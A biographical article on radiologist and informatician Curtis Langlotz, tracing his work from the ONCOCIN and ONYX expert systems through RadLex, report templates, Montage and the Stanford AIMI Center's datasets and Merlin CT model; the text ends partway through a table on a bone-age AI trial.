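# Curtis Langlotz: radiologist, informatician and director of Stanford's AIMI Center

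## Who is Curtis Langlotz, and how did he come to study AI in medicine?

Curtis Langlotz is an American radiologist and computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence in medicine since the early 1980s. At Stanford he is a professor of radiology, medicine and biomedical data science, a senior associate vice provost for research, and director of the Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging (AIMI). Stanford also lists him as associate director of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and as physician lead for imaging AI at Stanford Health Care. His laboratory trains neural networks, which learn patterns from large numbers of examples, to detect disease on medical images and reduce diagnostic errors. He is a past president of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), a large professional society. Journalists still ask him how AI is affecting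 radiology, most recently for Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

### Radiology, reports and informatics

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans (cross-sections of the body that a computer builds from X-rays), MRIs, ultrasounds and mammograms. Many patients never meet their radiologist, because another doctor orders the images, say for a cough that won't clear, and a technologist takes them. The radiologist then interprets them using the patient's symptoms and history.

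The result is the radiology report, a written account of the findings for the doctor who ordered the study. It usually describes what the images show and ends with an "impression", a few lines giving the likely diagnosis and sometimes the next step. The ordering doctor often acts on those lines without studying the images, so the wording matters a good deal. A US federal rule also gives patients access to their reports in real time, and according to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), they see nearly half of all reports before the ordering doctor does.

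Medical informatics is the study of how computers represent, store, search and use medical information. Imaging informatics is the part that deals with images and the reports on them. A typical small problem is that a naive search for pneumonia cases will also return reports that rule out pneumonia, because they contain the word. On a larger scale, Stanford Computational Medicine's *News & Announcements* describes algorithms that make sense of millions of medical records and AI models that guide care. The group was formerly called Biomedical Informatics Research, and AI has been part of informatics at Stanford for as long as Langlotz has been involved in it.

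### Shortliffe's group and the expert system

Langlotz earned four degrees at Stanford: an AB in human biology in 1981, an MS in computer science with a focus on AI in 1983, and an MD and a PhD in medical information sciences, both in 1989. His doctoral advisor was Edward Shortliffe, a physician with a Stanford PhD who ran the university's training program in medical information sciences from 1981, according to Shortliffe's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020).

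Shortliffe was already well known for MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antibiotics. MYCIN was an expert system, which means that it applied rules people had written down from experts' knowledge, rather than learning from data as the neural networks in Langlotz's laboratory now do. The rules were if-then statements, and a separate part of the program chained them together to reach a recommendation. Part of its appeal was that it could translate the rules it had used into English and show them to the doctor.

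Langlotz joined the successor project, ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer chemotherapy. In the early 1980s, as now, much cancer treatment took place inside formal experiments that compared one regimen with another. Each experiment has a protocol, a document that specifies who may enter, which drugs they get and when, and what data the doctors must collect. Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues describe the burden in *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management*. A protocol often ran to 40 or 60 pages and could call for eight to ten drugs, and a major cancer center might have 30 to 60 protocols going at once. Doctors in a busy clinic relied on memory, and some patients got too much or too little of a drug because nobody could recall or find the relevant detail.

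This was a shrewd choice of problem because much of the knowledge was already on paper. The hard part of building MYCIN-like systems had been getting experts to spell out what they knew. The team began with the protocols for Hodgkin's disease and the non-Hodgkin's lymphomas. They also encoded Stanford's most complex protocol, for a type of lung cancer, and its rules took only a month.

### How a protocol became advice

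ONCOCIN had two main parts. The Interviewer ran the screen on which the doctor entered the results of the day's visit, and the Reasoner applied the rules. Rule 75, which Shortliffe and colleagues print in English translation, covers the drugs in two combinations for Hodgkin's disease, MOPP and PAVe. It applies when the patient is starting the first cycle of treatment after one that the doctors broke off, and the patient's blood counts do not themselves call for a lower dose. The program then concludes that the dose should be 75 percent of the previous one.

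To see where the rule comes in, follow the program as it works out a dose. It runs through a fixed list of steps:

1. find the current "attenuated" dose, meaning the dose after any reduction
2. find the units of measurement
3. find the maximum the protocol allows
4. find the route by which the patient takes the drug
5. find the number of days
6. compute the final amount from the patient's body surface area

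The Reasoner first searches for rules that conclude something about the attenuated dose and finds Rule 75. Testing the rule's conditions requires data on the last cycle, which is in the patient's file, and the blood counts, which the doctor has just typed in. If the counts are low, Rule 75 fails. Unless something else has determined the dose, a fallback, Rule 78, then reduces it according to the white cell and platelet counts.

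The team wrote most of ONCOCIN from scratch because MYCIN's software framework was designed for a single consultation, while chemotherapy goes on for months. The new program had to handle repeated visits and, eventually, trends. It was also meant for doctors with little patience for slow machines. Shortliffe's group published two evaluations in 1985, one of which reported that data collection improved when physicians used the program.

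### Criticizing the doctor's plan

ONCOCIN gave its recommendation first, and the doctor then approved or changed it. In their first paper together, in 1983, Langlotz and Shortliffe tried the opposite order. The doctor would propose a treatment, and the program would critique it if it found a problem. This is closer to how a colleague behaves, and it leaves the decision with the doctor, who is responsible for it.

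ONCOCIN's design suggests why the change was difficult. Each rule produces a value for one item, such as a dose, whereas a critic has to start from someone else's value and decide whether the difference matters. If the program arrives at 75 percent and the doctor has written 80, Rule 75 contains nothing to show whether the gap is trivial or dangerous. The doctor's plan also doesn't include the reasons behind it. Five drug doses may all differ from the program's because of a single disagreement about the blood counts, and a useful critique would raise that disagreement once. One advantage was that ONCOCIN could inspect and translate its own rules, so it could justify its intermediate conclusions as well as its final advice. Shortliffe and colleagues cite the 1983 paper for that work.

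Better explanations could not fill the gaps in the protocols, though. When a patient's case took an unusual turn, the protocols often left the decision to the doctor. One lymphoma rule, for serious toxicity from the drug vincristine, was to "consider substituting velban". Another, for disease that had spread, was just to send the patient to the lymphoma clinic. An expert system built from such documents cannot give advice in the cases where a doctor would most like it.

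### ONYX

Langlotz responded with a second program, a planner for situations where the goals are vague, the effects of an action are uncertain, or the goals conflict and no plan can satisfy them all. *ONYX* (Langlotz, Fagan and colleagues, 1985) describes the planner while it was still in development. Cancer therapy has all three problems. Giving more of a drug, for example, may shrink the tumor but also destroy the bone marrow.

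ONYX planned in three steps. First, it used rules drawn from the general strategies of cancer doctors to produce a short list of plausible plans, since there are far too many possible schedules of drugs and doses to examine them all. Next, it simulated each plan on a model of how the body works to predict what might happen to the patient. ONYX differed from ONCOCIN most clearly in this step, because a simulation can address a case that no protocol author foresaw, provided the model of the body is good enough. Finally, it used decision theory to rank the plans by how well their predicted results met the goals of treatment.

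Decision theory is the mathematics of choosing when the results are uncertain. Robert Ledley and the radiologist Lee Lusted helped bring it into the study of diagnosis in 1959, but by the 1970s many AI researchers had given up on it. They objected that the necessary numbers were hard to get, the calculations grew too large, the methods rested on restrictive assumptions, and doctors do not think that way. Rules looked easier to use and closer to human reasoning. Langlotz was one of several Stanford doctoral students, including Gregory Cooper, David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz, who returned to probability and decision theory in the 1980s.

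### Probability, utility and a worked example

The theory needs two kinds of number. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how likely an outcome is if the doctor takes a given action. A utility measures how good that outcome would be for the patient, on any convenient scale. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

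EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

Under the theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility. For example, a patient could have either a full or a reduced dose of chemotherapy. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Utility | Probability, full dose | Probability, reduced dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remission, no serious side effect | 100 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
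| Remission with a serious side effect | 60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| No remission | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The full dose scores 0.40 × 100 + 0.30 × 60 = 58, and the reduced dose scores 0.50 × 100 + 0.10 × 60 = 56, so the full dose is slightly better. Now suppose the patient dreads the side effect and rates remission with it at 40 instead of 60. The full dose then scores 52 and the reduced dose 54, so the reduced dose is better, although only the patient's preferences have changed. The two plans tie when the patient rates remission with the side effect at 50.

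### Putting a rule of thumb on trial

Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986) used the same arithmetic in *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics* to test whether a rule from MYCIN prescribes the best action. A heuristic is a rule of thumb of the form "in this situation, do that". Whoever wrote the rule presumably had some idea of the risks and of what matters to patients, but the rule records only the conclusion. The 1986 method restores the missing probabilities and utilities, computes the expected utility of following the rule and of the alternatives, and plots how the result changes as those numbers vary. In the invented example above, the rule "always reduce the dose" would be right for patients below the tie point of 50 and wrong for those above it.

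Somebody still has to supply the numbers, which is the problem that drove people away from decision theory. I think the tie point is a fair part of the answer. To defend the rule, its author only needs to know that a patient's utility is safely under 50, not that it is exactly 43. If the estimates fall on both sides of 50, the person building the system learns that the rule is shaky, which they could not have learned from the if-then statement alone.

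In 1986 Langlotz also received the Society for Medical Decision Making's Lee B. Lusted Research Prize, named after the radiologist from the 1959 work.

The complaint that doctors do not think in expected utilities was harder to answer with a plot. In *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988) observed that human analysts can explain such advice intuitively by talking through a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and chance event. Their program used symbolic reasoning to produce similar explanations without the mathematics. An explanation can make a doctor more willing to accept advice without making the advice any better, and Langlotz much later distinguished trust from trustworthiness.

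Langlotz and Shortliffe extended the argument to the theory of AI in a 1989 paper on nonmonotonic logic. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows. Nonmonotonic logic lets a program draw a default conclusion, such as that a bird can fly, and withdraw it on learning that the bird is a penguin. Many AI researchers hoped to use such defaults for planning without any numbers. Langlotz and Shortliffe argued that the numbers are still there implicitly, because a default that guides action contains a judgment about how likely something is and another about how harmful a mistake would be. "Assume the patient tolerates the drug" may be sensible if the worst result is a rash but reckless if it is heart failure, even when the odds are identical. So, unlike a law of ordinary logic, a default that works for one planning problem may not work for another.

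His dissertation, also from 1989, was titled *A Decision Theoretic Approach To Heuristic Planning*, a fair description of his work throughout the decade.

### Why radiology?

ONCOCIN and ONYX both planned drug treatment and did not involve images. Langlotz's interest in radiology came instead from a clinical rotation in medical school. He told Iversen (2024), in *Are you ready for the annual RSNA meeting?*, that he used to spot the abnormality from the last row and wave for the teacher's attention, eager to answer. He liked that radiology "often had the answer to the diagnostic mysteries in the hospital", and compared fitting the images to the patient's story with solving a crossword. It was less clear to him at the start that the specialty would turn out to be digital and full of research questions for somebody with his training. After finishing at Stanford in 1989, he went to the Hospital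 of the University of Pennsylvania for his internship and radiology residency.

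## What did he build at the University of Pennsylvania and in business?

Langlotz finished his internship at Penn in 1990 and his radiology residency in 1994, then stayed on the faculty for 20 years, according to a 2016 RSNA biography. He was an associate professor of radiology by about 2006, according to Health Imaging's *Structured reporting as the potential future of radiology reporting*. The Org's directory page *Curt Langlotz* gives his later title as professor and vice chair for informatics.

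His subject changed from chemotherapy to the radiology report. In the 2016 interview *Zoom on Curtis P Langlotz*, he recalled that he "was struck by the haphazard methods radiologists use to create reports" when he started training. These reports were also a practical obstacle to AI. ONCOCIN could apply its rules because a doctor had typed each blood count into a labeled field on the screen. Radiology reports are almost entirely prose, which programs in the 1990s could do very little with.

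### One finding, many wordings

A chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia often shows a white patch where the lung should look dark. *Standard Lexicons, Coding Systems and Ontologies for Interoperability and Semantic Computation* (Wang, 2018) gives "consolidation" as the preferred term, but radiologists also write "airspace opacity", "parenchymal opacification" or "infiltrate". Another doctor will probably understand all four, but a computer search for "consolidation" will miss the other three, so any count based on it will be too low.

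Radiologists also vary in how they express doubt. Health Imaging's *Moving towards a unified language for radiology* reports that Langlotz cited studies of phrases such as "appears to be" and "most likely". This variation is harder to fix than inconsistent names for findings, because a committee can rule that two words mean the same thing but can't tell from a report how sure the radiologist was.

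Someone also has to read an ordinary radiology report to find the measurements in it. Charles Kahn, a Penn radiologist, described a follow-up scan of a patient with kidney cancer in which a lung lesion had grown from 12 to 17 mm. Suppose the scan was a chest CT with contrast (a dye that makes some tissues stand out) and the lesion was in the left upper lobe. Langlotz worked on ways to standardize each part of that record.

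### eDictation and the missing vocabulary

He first tried to capture the information while the radiologist was writing. In 1998 he launched eDictation, a company in Marlton, New Jersey. Its software opened a template for the type of exam, and the radiologist built the report by clicking on descriptive terms (Ridley, *eDictation aims to make dictation faster, cheaper*, 2002). A normal report could take a single click. The software stored the choices in a database, so a practice could later search them or track image quality.

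Langlotz told Ridley that some parts of a report would not suit strict coding, so the product included speech recognition and let radiologists switch from clicking to free text for a single sentence. He also said that it cost 30 percent less than transcription if a practice paid by the report, but he was the company's president and was selling the product. At the time, the company had tested it at one Philadelphia practice and had few customers.

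A click-based system needs a good list of terms to click on. The National Institutes of Health gave $98,563 in 2000–01 to Edict Systems, also of Marlton, for a click-based prototype, according to Grantome, a database of research grants. The entry lists two of Langlotz's papers, and Edict Systems was probably eDictation under another name. One aim of the grant was to find out how completely existing medical vocabularies covered imaging. Langlotz and Susan Caldwell published a paper on that question in 2002, and a history of RadLex in Radiology Business cites it on the need for a new vocabulary.

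### RadLex

The RSNA sponsored this vocabulary, called RadLex, and Langlotz chaired its first steering committee. The developers drew much of the content from SNOMED, a general medical terminology, and an older index from the American College of Radiology. Specialist committees then worked on the terms. According to W3C's *Radlex* (2006), anyone who wanted a change wrote to the steering committee's chair, who consulted the committee responsible for that part of the vocabulary.

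Langlotz announced version 1.0 of RadLex at the RSNA's 2006 meeting. By then the project involved 26 organizations, nine committees and 92 radiologists, according to Health Imaging's *RadLex terminology database gets official launch*. RadLex had 8,883 anatomical concepts, up from 5,308 a year earlier.

Each RadLex concept has a code, a preferred name and, where needed, synonyms. "Hepatocellular carcinoma", a liver cancer, has the code RID4271, and a program that uses RadLex can treat "HCC" and "hepatoma" as names for the same disease. RadLex also records how concepts are related. The left upper lobe (RID1327), where the lesion in the example is, is a *type* of upper lobe and a *part* of the left lung.

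The difference matters when a researcher searches for every report of a lesion in the left lung. The example report contains the phrase "left upper lobe" but may not contain the word "lung". Because a lobe is a part of a lung and not a type of lung, the program will find the report only if it follows the part links as well as searching for types of left lung. Informaticians call a vocabulary with such relationships an ontology.

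Diagnostic Imaging's *Researchers streamline pilot radiological lexicon* describes an outside test in which Marwede and colleagues compared the pilot version of RadLex with 250 chest CT reports. They extracted 512 relevant terms and could not find 164 of them, about a third, in RadLex. They also wanted more specific relationships and clear rules for coding a report.

RadLex has grown a lot since then, but unevenly. Filice and Kahn (2021), in *Biomedical Ontologies to Guide AI Development in Radiology*, count 46,636 entries, of which 38,165 are anatomical, 2,230 are clinical findings and 1,134 are imaging observations. Some imbalance makes sense because anatomy has so many parts to name. Still, RadLex covers a lesion's location in much more detail than its appearance, although image descriptions were among the things missing from general medical vocabularies. Filice and Kahn add that volunteers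 do much of the work and only a minority of the terms have definitions.

### The Playbook

Hospitals also use different names for the same exam. One may list the scan in the example as "CT chest with contrast" and another as "thorax CT, IV con". The RadLex Playbook gives each type of exam a standard name and code. A committee developed this common scheme from the exam names in hospitals' lists of billable services.

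The scheme is a set of slots, which Vreeman, Abhyankar and colleagues call a grammar in *The LOINC RSNA radiology playbook* (2018). In the example, the modality (the kind of imaging) is computed tomography, the body region is the chest, and the pharmaceutical is contrast injected into a vein. Other slots, such as left or right side and the patient's age group, are filled only when they distinguish one exam from another. Each combination of RadLex terms gets its own code.

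Langlotz's committee had promised the Playbook for the end of 2007, but the first version came out in 2011. Hospitals then contributed their own codes, and the list became large and inconsistent. The RSNA responded in 2015 with a smaller core set.

The RSNA's exam codes also had a rival in LOINC, an international standard maintained by the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis. Hospitals use LOINC widely for laboratory tests, and it had included radiology exams since 2000. Having two standards defeated much of the purpose, because every hospital had to choose between them. In 2013 the institute and the RSNA agreed to merge their work. LOINC codes became the main identifiers and the RSNA stopped issuing new exam codes, while RadLex continued to supply the terms in the slots. For example, the LOINC entry for CT links to RID10321, the RadLex code for computed tomography.

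The merger took until 2017 and involved edits to more than 5,600 LOINC terms. Some disputes were over small details such as word order. For scans both with and without contrast, LOINC had put "with" first and RadLex "without". The group chose to put "without" first because the scan without contrast happens first. Langlotz and six coauthors wrote the 2018 paper, and all seven contributed to the design. The team had six experts review each link between the two vocabularies but did not formally measure how often reviewers agreed.

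Giving up the RSNA's own codes was probably the right choice. US rules for electronic health records already required LOINC for some purposes, and Filice and Kahn report that few such vocabularies other than LOINC and SNOMED have made it into commercial products on a large scale. Shared exam names might also matter to patients, because hospitals compare their radiation doses through an American College of Radiology registry. A hospital can learn that its chest CTs use too much radiation only if the registry can match them with the same exams at other hospitals.

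### Report templates

Langlotz also founded the RSNA's reporting initiative, which built a library of report templates that work like forms. For the kidney cancer patient, a template could have fields for the lesion's location, current size and previous size. If the size fields contain 17 and 12 mm, a program can calculate the 5 mm of growth without interpreting prose.

The fields can carry RadLex codes behind the visible words. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* (2018) notes that synonyms, and even terms in different languages, can then map to the same code. A German and an American radiologist could each see a familiar word while their computers stored the same code. The RSNA later shared the project with the European Society of Radiology.

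By late 2014 the library had more than 200 templates, which users had downloaded over 2.4 million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. The RSNA offered the templates as examples for practices to adapt, and a practice that rewrites a template may lose the standard fields that computers use. According to *Improving radiology reporting locally and globally* (2024), uptake of structured reports still varies. Some radiologists lack training or fear losing autonomy, and many reporting programs lack the published templates.

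The same review warns that a generic template can do harm if it doesn't address the clinical question. A radiologist may fill in every field and still not tell the cancer doctor whether the treatment is working. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) observes that wording keeps drifting when software doesn't let doctors easily select the standard terms. RadLex and the templates made consistent reports possible, but they required extra work from radiologists, and most of the benefit went to others.

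### Montage

Montage Healthcare Solutions took the opposite approach. It let radiologists write as they liked and used software to find the information afterward.

The idea for Montage came from Penn, where colleagues kept asking William Boonn and Woojin Kim, two radiologists who knew a lot about computers, for data for research, safety or management. The data were in the department's information system, but getting them out meant asking a data analyst to write a database query. Boonn thought doctors should be able to search for themselves, as they did on Google. In early 2010 he and Kim launched Montage with Langlotz and another radiologist, Rajan Agarwal, according to a company profile in Radiology Business. Boonn became chief executive and Kim director of innovation. Langlotz has described himself as part of the founding team.

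The first version offered search and productivity figures. The founders then added natural language processing, software that extracts information from ordinary text. A department could use it to check how often patients had returned for recommended follow-up, even though no radiologist had entered the recommendation in a separate field. HealthExec's *Montage, Nuance team for radiology analytics* adds that radiologists could compare their findings with pathology results, which often confirm or rule out a suspected cancer.

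It was also useful during an ordinary reading. Boonn gave the example of a patient with dozens of earlier scans and an unusual finding on the latest one, when the radiologist wants to know whether the finding is new. In the kidney cancer case, a quick search could bring up the report that gave the lesion's size as 12 mm, and the radiologist could then open that scan for comparison.

Nuance Communications made PowerScribe, a leading program for dictating reports, and Montage needed a way to reach PowerScribe's users. Radiology Business dates the companies' partnership to November 2010. Dealroom's *Montage Healthcare Solutions*, an AI-written profile, dates it to late 2011 and says it became an exclusive reseller agreement, which let Nuance sell Montage's software to PowerScribe customers. Nuance bought Montage in 2016, on August 3 according to Dealroom, and later sold the software as mPower.

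Most claims about what Montage achieved come from people who were selling it. Boonn said it saved a significant amount of time, and a Nuance manager said it could shorten hospital stays by catching overdue procedures, but neither gave a measurement in the profile. The purchase is better evidence that the product had some value, at least to Nuance.

RadLex remained useful after Montage. Wang notes that hospitals can collect coded information as the radiologist writes, extract it later, or do both. Extraction software also works better with a list of synonyms, which RadLex provides. But Montage needed much less cooperation from radiologists. Langlotz's own research also moved toward extraction, and by 2016 his laboratory was using machine learning to extract concepts from narrative reports.

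### The other company

The RSNA's 2016 biography credits Langlotz with founding three companies. Besides Montage and eDictation, a directory page on The Org names ACCESS Radiology Corporation. That page is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology sees service as key to successful teleradiology networks* (1997), which reports that two Morgan Stanley bankers and two unnamed physicians from Penn's hospital founded Access Radiology in early 1992. Langlotz was a resident at the hospital at that time.

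The company sold equipment for teleradiology, which lets a radiologist read images from another site. It also ran a 24-hour support center that it said solved 95 percent of customers' problems without sending an engineer. In 1999 it changed its name to eMed Technologies and announced plans to go public, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Access plans initial stock offering and becomes eMed Technologies* (1999).

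Stanford also lists a 2001 "Best Information Technology Company" award to Langlotz from the New Jersey Technology Council. The award was almost certainly for eDictation, since Access was in Massachusetts and Montage did not yet exist.

### *The Radiology Report*

Langlotz spent ten years on *The Radiology Report* and published it in late 2015, after he had left Penn for Stanford. The book, subtitled a guide to "thoughtful communication", is for other medical professionals as well as radiologists. He told the 2016 interviewer that he wanted to gather the existing wisdom on how to create a good report. In the book, he treats reporting as communication with another person and as a skill that radiologists can improve.

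The project fit with his years of work on codes and templates, because he had long argued that structure should serve the reader too. At a meeting in about 2006, he said that structured reporting produced something close to a traditional report in form, while dictation and speech recognition tended to produce long strings of words. A computer can read from a code that a lesion is in the left upper lobe, but the radiologist still has to decide whether the lesion's growth belongs in the first line of the impression.

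He described his younger self as "a computer geek with a writing phobia". By his account, the book was Amazon's best-selling radiology title for most of that November and December.

### Professional societies

Langlotz held posts in several societies during these years. He was a trustee of the Society for Medical Decision Making from 1996 to 1998, a role that continued his doctoral interest in how doctors make decisions. In 2002 he founded the Radiology Alliance for Health Services Research and led it until 2004. Health services research examines how medical care works in practice, including its cost and quality. He sat on the board of the Association of University Radiologists from 2003 to 2010.

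From 2006 to 2008 he led the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). His Stanford profile gives his title as president, the RSNA's biography gives it as chair, and the 2016 interview uses both. During his term SIIM founded the American Board of Imaging Informatics and set up a formal program to certify people who ran imaging systems. He was president of SIIM's college of fellows from 2015 to 2018.

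The American College of Medical Informatics elected him a fellow in 2008. He was on the board of the American Medical Informatics Association at the time of the 2016 interview.

### Sirona Medical

Langlotz returned to the radiology software business in 2025, when he joined the board of Sirona Medical. The company sells Unify, a cloud-based system for radiology practices, and had raised a total of $108 million, according to AuntMinnie's *Langlotz joins Sirona Medical board of directors*. Later that year he published a forecast of how AI, including AI report drafting, would affect radiologists' working hours.

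## What has he led at Stanford and in the RSNA?

Langlotz returned to Stanford in 2014 as a professor of radiology. Until 2024 he was also the department's associate chair for information systems and, at Stanford Health Care, medical informatics director for radiology. In that role he set strategy for the radiology practice's computer technology, according to RSNA (2022). He became senior associate vice provost for research in 2024, and RSNA's *Building Intelligent Connections* (2024) lists him under that title.

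### The AIMI Center

By the mid-2010s, neural networks were winning annual image recognition contests, and some could write captions for photographs. In *Developing a Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Langlotz, Kim and colleagues (2024) compare captioning to the work of radiologists and pathologists. But computer scientists had little medical data to work with, because hospitals restrict access to it to protect patients' privacy.

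Stanford set up the AIMI Center in 2018 with money from the clinical departments of Radiology, Pathology and Medicine. Langlotz has directed it from the start. The center began with imaging and later added other data, such as medical records and genomics.

The center generally doesn't hire its own faculty. Professors stay in their departments and use the center's services as affiliates. In 2024 the paid staff was an executive director, two managers and a half-time assistant, and faculty volunteers led areas such as education and ethics.

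The number of affiliates varies with the date of the source. Langlotz gave a figure of over 140 in an early talk, reported in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford center uses AI and machine learning to expand data*. The 2024 paper gives over 200 in 20 departments, about a third of them active in research with outside funding. His Stanford University profile lists over 150, but it also still lists him as president of the RSNA, so that number is probably out of date.

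### Student projects and seed grants

The center's project course, the Healthcare AI Bootcamp, pairs engineering students with doctors. On the first day, doctors present clinical problems and the datasets that might help solve them. Students then form teams and work on the projects for one or two quarters, earning course credit. The doctors get free programming help, and the students work on a real problem. More than 100 students have taken part.

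The first project produced algorithms that identify patients at high risk of dying within a year, so their care teams can ask what treatment they would want. Stanford now uses them in three care settings. Langlotz and colleagues report that the hospital's rate of advance care planning rose from 3 percent to over 25 percent. That rate doesn't show whether patients later received the care they had asked for.

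The center also gives small grants so that researchers can collect the early results they need to win larger ones. In 2019 it funded seven projects for a year at $75,000 each. Five of them later received National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants worth $7.2 million in total.

The paper reports this as a 15:1 return, but seven grants of $75,000 come to $525,000, so the ratio is closer to 14:1. A bigger problem is that the paper has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the five would have won NIH money anyway, as Stanford researchers with good ideas often do.

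In 2021 the center raised the grants to $100,000 a year for two years. With matching funds from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and the pathology department, it spent $1.2 million on six projects. It ran a similar round in 2023.

### Building the datasets

To train a model, researchers need thousands of scans in a usable form, preferably linked to what happened to the patients. The center helped move millions of radiology studies, all of Stanford's since 2011, into a searchable research archive that links them to the patients' electronic records.

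Langlotz and his coworkers wrote software that removes patients' identities from radiology reports by finding names, dates and other identifiers and replacing them with realistic fakes. The method is called "hide in plain sight" because if the software misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones. Other laboratories have used the program more than 10 million times.

The center has also built a working copy of a radiology reading room. It connects the research archive to a test version of the medical record, dictation software and a PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores and displays images. Researchers can watch how radiologists use an algorithm there without putting patients at risk.

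### Open data and teaching

By 2024 the center had released 20 datasets with over 384,000 images. The best known contains 223,000 labeled chest X-rays, and researchers around the world use it to compare algorithms. Software removes the identifiers from each item before a person checks it.

The Stanford AIMI Center now has over 32 datasets for research and commercial use. They are free for non-commercial research, according to the center's *AIMI Shared Datasets*. In 2024, Langlotz and colleagues were planning to charge companies for licenses to help pay for the program.

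The center's online course on AI in health care had attracted over 17,000 learners by 2024. That year, about 2,000 high school students applied for 50 summer internships with the center. In June 2026 the center held its annual symposium, a half-day meeting on AI for children's health, and a summit for academics and companies.

### Companies and money

By 2024, sixteen companies had joined the center's industry program, and the center's faculty and students had started ten companies. One startup licensed an algorithm that measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a warning sign of heart disease, on chest CTs that doctors ordered for other reasons. In a clinical trial, telling patients and their doctors about the calcium raised the use of statins, which lower cholesterol, from 7 percent to more than 50 percent. The Food and Drug Administration has cleared the algorithm.

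Langlotz has a financial interest in this market. In the 2024 paper, he disclosed stock or options in several companies, including Bunkerhill Health, where he was on the board, and Sirona Medical, which he advised. Google Cloud, Microsoft, GE Healthcare and others had given grants or gifts to Stanford for his work.

The paper gives no annual budget for the center but says it was "not yet financially self-sustaining". It also describes a funding gap that affects most hospitals. The NIH and industry pay for new methods, and hospitals expect to buy finished products, so none of them wants to pay for turning a promising algorithm into something doctors can use. Langlotz and colleagues add that a proper evaluation would compare the center with other ways of organizing such research, which nobody had yet done.

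### Merlin

Merlin is an AI model for abdominal CT scans. A single scan can contain 300 or more images and take a radiologist 20 minutes to interpret. Most earlier models trained on both images and reports could handle only two-dimensional images, such as chest X-rays, but Merlin processes the whole three-dimensional scan at once.

Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues first described the model in a 2024 preprint, *Merlin*, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. Langlotz is a coauthor. The senior author is Akshay Chaudhari, another Stanford professor, according to NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026).

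The team trained Merlin on 15,331 Stanford scans. Each came with its radiology report and the diagnosis codes from the same hospital visit, so no one had to label the images by hand. One part of Merlin turns a scan into a list of 512 numbers, and another part does the same with text. Training adjusts both parts until a scan's numbers are close to those of its own report and far from those of other patients' reports. Merlin also learns to predict the diagnosis codes.

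The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is highest, at 1, when two lists of numbers *a* and *b* point in the same direction:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To check a scan for ascites, or fluid in the abdomen, a doctor could give Merlin phrases such as "large volume ascites present" and "no ascites". Merlin turns the phrases into numbers and compares them with the numbers for the scan. If the scan is closer on average to the phrases for "present", Merlin labels it as showing ascites. The same method works for other findings with no further training.

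Across 30 findings, Merlin's average F1 score was 0.741 on Stanford scans that the team had held back and 0.647 on scans from another hospital. F1 combines precision, the share of Merlin's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of real findings it catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These scores are less impressive than they look. The team used equal numbers of scans with and without each finding, so a program that labeled every finding as present would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. Merlin's F1 was higher than that at Stanford but not at the other hospital. There, it did well on large, obvious findings, such as an enlarged spleen, but worse on appendicitis and on free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel. Still, it beat the other models the team tried on the same task.

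Merlin's results on diagnosis codes are stronger. Given one scan from a patient with a particular diagnosis and one from a patient without it, Merlin picked the right scan 81 percent of the time, averaged over 692 diagnoses. The team also trained it further to predict which healthy patients would develop one of six chronic diseases within five years. Given one patient who developed a disease and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly about three-quarters of the time, against 68 percent for a model not trained on reports and codes. The training data for that task included only 69 to 136 patients per disease who later developed it.

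The team tested Merlin on 44,098 scans from three outside sites, including 6,243 chest CTs. Merlin's original training had not covered the chest, but with a small extra layer trained for these scans, it matched or beat models built for the chest.

One of the most useful steps in training Merlin was to use single sections of radiology reports as well as whole reports. Without this step, the F1 score at Stanford fell from 0.741 to 0.656. Stanford's reports usually describe organs such as the liver and spleen in separate sections, which software found by matching patterns in the text. This method works only if radiologists organize their reports consistently, which Langlotz had promoted for years with his report templates.

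After further training, Merlin can also draft reports, but it tends to leave out abnormal findings. In one example from Blankemeier and colleagues, the draft omits the patient's gallstones. A radiologist checking such a draft has to notice what is missing, which is harder than correcting a wrong sentence. Langlotz's later forecast for radiologists' working hours depends heavily on report drafting.

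Before the RSNA's 2024 meeting, he predicted that medicine would have a "ChatGPT moment" once developers trained medical models on amounts of data comparable to ChatGPT's, according to HCB News' *Dr. Curtis Langlotz*. Merlin's training set is far smaller. The team trained the model in about 160 hours on a single graphics processor, and its results improved as they added scans. They have released the model and 25,494 scans with the accompanying reports.

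### The bone-age trial

The Merlin team worked with stored scans. An earlier Stanford project tested AI during radiologists' daily work, a harder test because doctors can ignore good advice or follow bad advice.

Doctors who suspect a growth disorder often X-ray a child's hand to see how mature the bones are. The radiologist estimates a skeletal age, which the doctor compares with the child's real age. A team led by David Eng trained an algorithm to make the estimate, using images from an RSNA competition. Langlotz chaired the study and Safwan Halabi was principal investigator, according to a copy of the registry record on Syfrah. The study ran at six US hospitals from July 2018 to August 2019.

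The researchers randomly assigned each X-ray to a reading with or without AI. In the AI group, the radiologist saw the algorithm's estimate and could accept or change it, much as doctors had done with ONCOCIN's doses. Four experts working without AI provided the reference answer. Ridley (2021), in *AI aids assessment of skeletal age on radiographs*, gives the results for the 93 radiologists:

| | Without AI | With AI |
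|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 739 | 792 |
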